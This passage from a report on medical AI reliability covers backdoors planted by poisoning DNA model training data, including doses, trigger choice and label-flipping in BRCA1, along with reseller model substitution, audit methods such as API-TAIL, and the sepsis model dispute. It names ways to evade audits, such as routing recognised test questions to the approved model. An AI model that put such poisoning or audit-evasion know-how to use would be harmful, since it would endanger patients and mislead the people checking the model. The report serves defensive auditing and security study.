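Defences worked better against some attacks than others. Training HyenaDNA on altered sequences raised the share of its accuracy that it kept under TextFooler from 12% to 84%. Against BertAttack, no defence preserved more than 22% of any model's accuracy. When Luo and colleagues stored DNABERT-2 in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but save memory, TextFooler's success rate fell from 92% to 20%. A vendor's robustness test therefore applies only to the exact version tested.

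### Backdoors from poisoned DNA

An attacker who poisons a DNA model's training data does not need access to patient files. These models learn from public collections that accept submissions from many laboratories and already contain many accidental errors. Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) identified more than two million contaminated entries in GenBank, one of the largest of these collections.

In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured how much deliberate corruption it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million weights and a version of GENERator with 800 million from scratch to continue DNA sequences. In a small share of the training sequences, they inserted a short trigger and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed pattern, such as the letter A repeated a thousand times.

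The three triggers tested were a TATA box, a binding site for CTCF, and an artificial sequence found nowhere in the training data. A TATA box is a common signal near the start of genes, and CTCF is a protein that helps fold DNA.

None of the triggers had a detectable effect when less than about 0.35% of sequences were poisoned. Above that level, the backdoor's success rate rose steeply. In Evo 2, the CTCF trigger produced the planted pattern in 14% of tests with 0.42% of sequences poisoned, in more than 80% at about 0.6%, and in every test at 0.69%. By 1%, five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked in more than 90% of tests. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on sequences without the trigger.

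The backdoors also responded to near matches. With one wrong letter in the CTCF trigger, Evo 2 still produced the planted pattern in 40% of tests and GENERator in 54%. A patient's natural variation could therefore set off a backdoor.

The sixth combination, the TATA box in GENERator, never worked, even at a dose of 2%. GENERator processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the TATA trigger ended in the third most common of the 4,096 possible blocks. During training, that block appeared about 31 million times in normal DNA, followed by ordinary sequence, and only about 27,000 times before the planted pattern, so the normal examples overwhelmed the poisoned ones. The same kind of trigger succeeded in Evo 2, which processes one letter at a time.

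Koilakos and colleagues compare this to choosing the word "the" as a trigger in an English text. They express the balance as a ratio:

ρ = poisoned examples / normal occurrences of the trigger's last block

The ratio was about 0.0009 for the TATA box, at least 0.004 for the CTCF site, and about 0.004 for the artificial sequence. A defender could use this to narrow a search for backdoors to triggers that end in rare blocks. But one failure and two successes are too few to establish where the limit lies, and an attacker who knows how the model processes DNA can pick a rarer trigger.

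Koilakos and colleagues also poisoned a larger, ready-made model during fine-tuning, the further training that many developers use to adapt a model to a new task. They fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with about 7 billion weights on 50,000 sequences around ClinVar variants. Poisoning 860 sequences (1.7%) made the backdoor work in 11.8% of tests, and poisoning 1,720 (3.4%) raised this to 76%. The backdoor activated only in response to the trigger or something close to it.

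In all these experiments, the backdoor made the model generate meaningless DNA, but an annotation service has no reason to use a model to generate DNA. The experiments show that a trigger can take control of a DNA model, but not whether a trigger could make a model classify a harmful variant as harmless.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The team concentrated the poisoned examples towards the end of training, when the model had little time to unlearn them, so the doses are probably the minimum an attacker would need. The two models trained from scratch are small. The artificial trigger would work in practice only if the attacker could also insert it into the patient's data. Simple software could find a thousand As in a row, although Koilakos and colleagues stress that people cannot spot corrupted DNA by reading it.

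### Comparison with medical language models

Corrupting a text model appears to take much less poisoned data. In an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025), medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text increased errors. Koilakos and colleagues note that the poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

The gap between 0.001% and 1% is smaller than it looks, because Alber and colleagues counted altered tokens, while Koilakos and colleagues counted every sequence that contained any poison. They altered only about a thousand of the 98,304 letters in each poisoned GENERator sequence. Measured by altered letters, the CTCF backdoor became reliable at a dose of about 0.01% in GENERator and 0.09% in Evo 2, which is still about ten to ninety times the dose in the text experiment.

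The attacks also had different aims. Alber and colleagues made false statements more frequent in general, with no trigger, whereas the DNA backdoor had to produce one exact pattern when triggered. Increasing errors may take less poisoned data than achieving near-perfect control. It may also be easier to discover, since a doctor who asks about the affected subject might see a false answer, while a backdoor stays hidden until someone submits the trigger. Either kind of attack could take a long time to detect, and one estimate for health care AI is six to twelve months.

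### Corrupted labels in BRCA1

The last experiment by Koilakos and colleagues comes closest to clinical use. The team corrupted a classifier's training labels and left the DNA unchanged. They used 3,644 single-letter BRCA1 variants with laboratory-measured effects. Of these, 823 stopped the gene from working and 2,821 did not.

For each variant, the team ran the larger Evo 2 model on the normal and altered sequences and subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other. They trained a simple classifier on the differences. They then reversed the labels in one part of the gene, BRCT, so that harmful variants were labeled harmless and harmless ones harmful. They left the labels in another part, RING, unchanged. Harmful variants in either part greatly raise the risk of cancer.

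| Share of BRCT labels reversed | AUROC in BRCT |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.849 |
| 10% | 0.826 |
| 20% | 0.817 |
| 40% | 0.793 |
| 60% | 0.732 |
| 80% | 0.576 |
| 100% | 0.415 |

Reversing every BRCT label lowered AUROC in RING only from 0.849 to 0.791. This required 1,736 false labels, or 47.6% of the training data. Reversing 10% of the BRCT labels, about 174 variants, had little effect. An attacker who could corrupt only a few entries would therefore achieve much less than the full reversal suggests.

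The classifier's AUROC of 0.415 is closer to guessing than to inversion, which would give a value near 0.15. Its estimates for BRCT variants were also not very confident, clustering between 0.3 and 0.4. Koilakos and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an inverted classifier that would give doctors "confidently wrong guidance". The practical danger is that harmful variants no longer stand out, so nobody follows them up.

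AUROC across the whole gene fell from 0.886 to 0.661. A tester who knew the earlier figure would notice the drop, but one who saw only the new figure might blame noisy data or a weak model and would have no reason to suspect one region in particular. Separate scores for BRCT and RING would show immediately where the problem was.

Errors in one gene affect a predictor's average accuracy far less when the predictor covers thousands of genes. Pejaver and colleagues calibrated 13 tools on 11,834 variants from 1,914 genes, about six per gene. If a predictor began to misjudge all six variants in a typical gene, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. Even for a gene with 100 test variants, the drop would be less than one percentage point.

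The same weakness causes errors even without an attack. Chen and colleagues examined REVEL's scores for MSH2, a gene linked to inherited bowel cancer. The scores gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of variants with known effects under the standard genome-wide thresholds, and for 93% under thresholds set for MSH2 alone.

Testing each gene separately requires enough variants with known effects, and most genes have too few. Chen and colleagues could set separate thresholds for only 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease. For another 2,637, they grouped protein regions where a predictor's scores follow a similar pattern. A vendor could group its accuracy tests in the same way, but a fault affecting only one gene's results might then not show in the group's average.

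The test also needs correct labels from a source the attacker could not alter. Koilakos and colleagues scored the classifier against the original laboratory measurements. If they had used the reversed labels, the AUROC of 0.415 in BRCT would have become 0.585, and the poisoned classifier would have appeared better than chance. A vendor that trains and tests on the same public database risks making this error.

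No clinical annotation service is known to classify variants with a model built like the ones in these experiments. The predictors that laboratories commonly use are older, and many of their scores are stored in fixed tables. False entries added to ClinVar today cannot change REVEL scores calculated years ago, but they could affect future predictors trained on it. They could also reach patients without any AI model, because annotation services look up ClinVar's classifications directly. When Pejaver and colleagues built their test data, they excluded entries that lacked review details or on which laboratories disagreed. A laboratory can apply the same filter to a service's results, but a false entry from a single laboratory that supplied the required details would still pass.

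## A different model behind the same name

A hospital can test a model, approve it and then receive answers from a different one that carries the same name.

A hospital can receive a different model under the same label. A reseller may commit fraud by selling a cheap model under an expensive model's name. A vendor may cut costs without telling customers, for example by storing the model's weights at lower precision or giving it less time to reason. A vendor may also update a model in good faith and keep the old name.

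### Unofficial resellers

The companies that make the best-known language models do not sell access in every country, and some researchers cannot afford their prices. Other businesses resell access without permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and tests whether they deliver the models they advertise.

The team started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The team then searched public code for the resellers' web addresses and found 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the team finished the paper. The count excludes openly documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

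Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the resellers, which they call A, E and H. They chose these three because they were popular and open to the public and sold GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Between September and December 2025, the team sent the same questions to each reseller and to the official APIs, and repeated every test three times. They tested eight models at each reseller, for 24 combinations of model and reseller.

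The medical test covered three of the eight models and used 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's official API but averaged 36.95% through the resellers. The table gives the share of correct answers in the first run.

| Model | Official API | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
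| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 36.9% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.9% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

In one question, a woman in labour with major bleeding asks to move to another hospital because hers is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. Through the official API, Gemini correctly chose to treat her and transfer her after a written request. Through all three resellers, it chose to transfer her only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

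The collapse affected only one of the three models. GPT-5-mini did about as well through the resellers as through the official API, and DeepSeek-Chat lost at most 3.5 percentage points. A researcher who had checked a reseller only with GPT-5-mini would have had no reason to distrust that reseller's Gemini service.

### Which models the resellers were running

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting method to identify the models. It sends chosen questions and finds the closest match among 60 known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the model matched but its answers were unusually far from the official ones.

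Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this test at all three resellers, so substitution probably does not explain its collapse on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but made it reason less before answering, which would save money. The nearly identical scores at the three resellers suggest a common cause. However, on competition mathematics, where reasoning should matter most, a separate statistical comparison found no difference between the official Gemini answers and those from any reseller. When the team tried that comparison on known substitutions, it missed about one in five, so the cause remains uncertain.

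Some of the 11 mismatches look like fraud. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two resellers charged the full official price. In four other cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, from the same company, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

The fingerprints can also be wrong. The fingerprint of DeepSeek-Chat from reseller H matched Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. But on 94% of the medical questions, the reseller's model and the official DeepSeek were either both right or both wrong. A small model from another company would be unlikely to match DeepSeek that closely, so either the fingerprint was mistaken or the reseller used different models at different times. In a test on six set-ups the team built, the method was right 96% of the time. Those set-ups used only models on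 the method's list, and the method cannot identify any other model.

Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's prices and how much accuracy its customers lost across the 24 combinations, though 24 is a small sample for such an analysis.

The documented customers of these resellers are researchers, and the study identifies no hospital or medical product among them. Hospitals usually get language models under contract. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, for example, describes how the American hospital system UW Health used GPT-4 in 2023 through Epic, its health record software supplier. A reseller could still affect a hospital indirectly. If researchers unknowingly tested a weakened or substituted model, a hospital that relied on their paper would choose a model based on a different model's results.

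### Cost-saving by vendors

A company that runs a model on its own servers can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. The model's name is still accurate in a sense, but its answers can change. Not all companies disclose the quantization.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares open models on commercial services with local copies of the same models. For each question, the test takes one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The local model scores every answer by how unexpected its words are, and the test finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100. Over many questions, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, so ranks that bunch together mean the service is running something different.

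The test found a difference in 96% of trials when the company Nebius hosted a small Llama model, and in 99% when Novita hosted the same model. It found one in only 9% of trials when Zhu and colleagues ran the model on a different graphics card.

A difference in settings can also produce these results, so they do not prove that either company was cutting costs. An older test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

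The rank-based test can also miss models stored at lower precision. It had some success detecting models stored in 4-bit numbers but almost none with 8-bit numbers, which are more precise. Such a slight change may do little harm to most answers, but passing the test does not show that it is harmless for a particular medical task.

None of these experiments involved a medical AI vendor. They show that a customer could struggle to detect this kind of cost-saving, but not how often it happens in health care.

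### Updates that change the answers

Ordinary updates are much better documented in medicine. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4 on transcripts of 321 phone calls with participants in a heart disease trial. The model answered five questions about each call, such as whether the patient had died, gone into hospital or had surgery. The team ran the same transcripts through GPT-4 on three dates and compared its answers with the judgments of trained staff.

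| GPT-4 tested in | Overall agreement | True "yes" answers found | True "no" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

In four months, GPT-4's error rate on true "no" answers rose from 9.2% to 19.2%. By April 2025, overall agreement had returned almost exactly to its starting point, but the model now got far fewer "no" answers wrong and missed about twice as many "yes" answers as in 2023. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement would not have noticed this change, even though missing a death or operation can matter much more than falsely reporting one.

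An update can also improve one skill and weaken another. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) tested two releases that were both called Claude 3.5. From the July release to the October release, accuracy on translated questions about medical research rose from 33.1% to 50.3%, but accuracy on 464 emergency medicine questions fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, or about 18 more wrong answers.

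The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer to many of the research questions was "yes" and some models favoured "yes". The benchmark also marked incorrectly formatted answers as wrong, so part of either change may reflect formatting rather than medical knowledge. Format still matters, though, when hospital software has to read the answer. Moëll and colleagues expect that hospitals will need to run such tests before they accept an update.

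Other changes have improved performance. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024, with "GPT-4" selected both times. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. Web browsing was switched on, so the model may have looked up some answers. The public website also does not show which version of GPT-4 is running.

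The direction of change is less clear on harder clinical decisions. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines and others moved them further away. Chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so updates may not account for every change.

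These updates also weaken the published evidence. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter to a medical journal, Bing Zhang (2026) points out that "GPT-4" has referred to several versions that behaved differently. A review that averages studies of "GPT-4" may therefore describe a model that no hospital can buy. Under the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline, researchers should state the name, version and date of the model they tested.

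Medical device makers may need a regulator's approval, or an approved change plan, before changing a model. The models in these studies were general products that their developers could update at any time.

### Why an accuracy check can miss substitution

A hospital would quickly find out if every request went to a model as weak as the resellers' Gemini. On 20 questions like those in MedQA, the model would answer about seven correctly, when the hospital would expect about 17. A vendor that replaces the model for only some requests is much harder to catch.

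Suppose a hospital sends 500 requests a month to an approved model that is 90% accurate, and the vendor secretly sends 10% of them to a cheaper model that is 70% accurate. The cheaper model makes 15 errors on those 50 requests, where the approved model would have made five, so patients are exposed to 10 extra errors a month.

Overall accuracy barely moves:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

Now suppose the hospital checks 200 cases with known answers. Even if the vendor is honest, the result will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

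√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The two-point drop is smaller than this. If the hospital sets its alarm so that an honest vendor triggers it at most 5% of the time, the check will detect the substitution only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the hospital would need almost 1,500 cases, which is three months of requests, and someone would have to determine the right answer to each.

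### Looking for outliers with API-TAIL

An audit can use much more than whether each answer is right. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that looks for individual answers the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model, not the correct diagnoses.

The auditor starts by collecting answers from the service, typically 200, each to a different question. The local copy of the claimed model then reads each answer token by token. At every position, it calculates how probable each possible next token was. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is

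s = −log(probability of that token)

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Some positions are naturally less predictable than others, so the method also calculates the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that position, H, and the variance around it, v. Adding these up over the whole answer gives a score:

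z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv

An answer typical of the claimed model scores near zero. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

Honest services can also produce unusual scores because they choose different settings, such as temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. The auditor usually does not know the service's temperature, so the method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. This largely removes any shift common to all the answers, but if another model wrote a tenth of them, many of those should still stand out.

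Finally, the method counts the answers that score above 3, and a service fails the audit if its count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 plausible honest settings. For each setting, they found a count that honest audits exceeded at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts. The thresholds ranged from five to eight such answers out of 200.

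### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, at 26 commercial services that appeared to be honest. They used short answers of at most 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400. For Qwen, the highest false alarm rate at any service was 3.5% with short answers and 0.2% with long ones. For Gemma, it was 0.3% with short answers and 6.9% with long ones.

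The researchers simulated cheating by mixing real answers from cheaper models with answers from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the method detected the cheating at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It worked best for Gemma, with a detection rate of at least 89% in every setting. The results for Qwen depended on which model was substituted.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
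|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from Qwen's developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The method failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and producing long answers. The detection rate there never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of the answers substituted. The same old release was much easier to detect when another company ran it, so the way a company runs a model can hide a substitution. This matters in medicine because chart summaries are long and using an older release is an obvious way for a vendor to save money.

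Under the same conditions, the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues never detected 10% substitution in the main comparisons. The test checks for a shift across all the answers, and when its threshold allows for the many settings an honest company might use, a small share of substituted answers doesn't cause a large enough shift to cross it. But Mei and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using an adapted version of the test and only short answers.

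A failed audit does not prove fraud. One company openly adds its own instructions to every request, and its Qwen service failed 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used long ones. An auditor who tested a clinical product without knowing its hidden instructions could likewise accuse an honest vendor of fraud.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics card, so a hospital that uses an open model through an outside company can afford one. Neither API-TAIL nor the rank-based test can audit a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, because only the developer has the weights needed to calculate the probabilities.

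### What remains for closed models

A hospital that gets a closed model through an intermediary can send the same questions to the developer's official API and compare the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. A hospital that buys directly from the developer has no independent copy to check against, so it can only compare the model's current answers with those it gave when the hospital approved it.

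A hospital can check whether the model has changed by running a fixed set of test cases before it starts using the model, then every month and after each announced update. It should compare the individual answers as well as the total score. In the reseller study, DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy through reseller A was only 3.5 points below the official figure, but 13% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the hospital also has to run the set several times at the start to learn how much change is normal.

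The test cases have to be hard enough to distinguish the approved model from a cheaper one. The model that reseller H offered as GPT-4o-mini had a fingerprint matching Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), but GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% on competition mathematics and Qwen scored 3.3%. A hospital that tested only routine cases might find no difference and then get worse answers about its most complicated patients.

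A hospital can avoid unexpected updates by pinning the model version. Many APIs let customers request a dated release, such as gpt-4-0613, instead of a general name that moves to each new release. Pinning gives the hospital time to test the next version before it switches, but only until the vendor retires the old one. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) advises laboratories to record the version they validated and to test again after a vendor's update. If the hospital also stores the version name with each result, it can later find the patients affected by a faulty release.

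These measures work well against honest changes, but a dishonest vendor could get around them. The simplest way would be to return another model's answer under the pinned version's name. A vendor could also recognise test questions and send only those to the approved model. A fixed set is especially easy to recognise because the same text arrives every month. Fingerprinting has a similar weakness because it relies on unusual questions. Mei and colleagues also cite research showing that a company can fake a fingerprint.

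Zhu and colleagues recommend test questions that look like ordinary traffic and that the auditor sends only once. A hospital could use recent cases, with names removed, in which doctors have since confirmed the diagnosis. It would have to keep collecting new cases, and it could not directly compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. Even then, if a vendor used a different model for a small, random share of requests, the test results could stay within the normal variation, as in the example of 500 requests a month.

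A hospital also cannot use tests on other questions to establish which model answered a particular request about a patient. It would need evidence from the machine that ran the model, such as the hardware attestation that Cai and colleagues evaluated in their audit of model substitution.

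## A sepsis score that outside testing contradicted

A model can reach a hospital unaltered and still be much less accurate than the vendor's figures suggest. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment improves the chance of survival.

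Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released the model in 2018. The model is a closed vendor product, but it runs inside Epic's record system, so the hospital does not send data to a remote API. It recalculates each patient's score from chart data every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

### The first independent test

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2021. They compared the tool's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults at the university's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The team defined sepsis by combining US public health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of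 inflammation and organ failure.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documents listed it as 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At this threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed two thirds of all sepsis cases (1,709).

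Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model detected, 660 received antibiotics in time and 183 did not. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

### How the score spread

By 2021, 170 Epic customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the score. It came with a record system that more than half of American hospitals and health systems already had. The evidence for its accuracy came from Epic's confidential documents and from studies that Epic reported jointly with researchers at health systems.

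Epic denies that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. But a hospital cannot tell from such a formula how many of its own sepsis cases the score will catch. To find out, it has to compare scores with its patients' outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally.

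Staff were unlikely to notice the problem in daily use because a missed case produces no alert and false alarms are common with sepsis prediction models generally.

### The dispute over thresholds and timing

Epic replied that Michigan's threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's figures.

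Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added. Whether finding them justifies checking nearly 7,000 depends on how long each check takes and what else the staff could be doing.

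The more important disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. According to the University of Michigan, Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

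The timing of the scores matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10 a.m., and the patient meets the formal criteria at noon. The order raises the score soon after 10. An evaluation that counts every score up to noon credits the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment.

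The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how much this affected the results. Researchers reanalysed the scores of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, using three different cut-off times.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

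Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. Before they ordered one, when a warning would have been most useful, the score predicted sepsis little better than chance.

The first version also performed poorly at other hospitals, including the two studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

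Epic has pointed to evidence that its model benefits patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one study suggesting that the model improves outcomes. That study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. They warn that staff who are more alert to sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

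### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

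Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The table shows the results when each system's threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
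| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUROC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The new version is a real improvement, and its result on these early scores largely answers the objection about timing.

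One hospital's threshold may not suit another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

Even the 60% figure is too favourable. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

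How researchers count alerts also matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in two ways. The usual method takes one score per stay. The team used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who had it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one.

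This method makes the model look better than it is. It ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm because their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The second method checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When the team simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each alert, AUROC fell further, to 0.53, because an early false alert could mute a later correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, so a hospital that does so should test the muted system too.

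The figure of 0.62 may be unusually low. Dutta and colleagues also assessed scores one by one over an eight-hour window and found an AUROC of 0.84. Their model was trained on local patients, whereas Tufts used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, which is a harder test because it removes the easy comparison between newly arrived patients and those in hospital for days.

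### Testing a model from the outside

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy without having its weights. It can run the model silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff, and later compare the scores with the patients' diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston before deciding whether to switch on the alerts.

Keeping alerts silent during testing matters because alerts can change the outcomes they predict. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Alerts can also make accurate predictions look wrong. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes how early treatment improves the outcomes of high-risk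 patients, so a model retrained on the new data may learn that such patients are low-risk.

The hospital then has to decide which patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report different figures for the same model without either making a mistake. Automated definitions can also miss cases. If nobody suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, Sepsis-3 classifies the patient as not having sepsis, and the lack of an alert from the model counts as correct. Doctors would have to review a sample of charts to find such cases.

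The test must also include enough cases. Suppose a hospital expects the model to catch 62% of sepsis cases, as at Tufts, and wants to measure this share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.62 × (1 − 0.62) / 0.05² ≈ 363

At Tufts, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, so the test would require 11,000 stays to include 363 sepsis cases. Tufts would reach that number in about four weeks. The two small "critical access" hospitals in the Boston study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so they would need almost 20 months even if they pooled their data.

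An average can also hide poor results for some patients. At Tufts, AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. About a third of the patients in this group without sepsis set off an alert. Among patients under 34, the model caught only 35% of cases, but with just 54 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. A hospital needs hundreds of cases in a subgroup to get a precise figure for it.

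### Decline after installation

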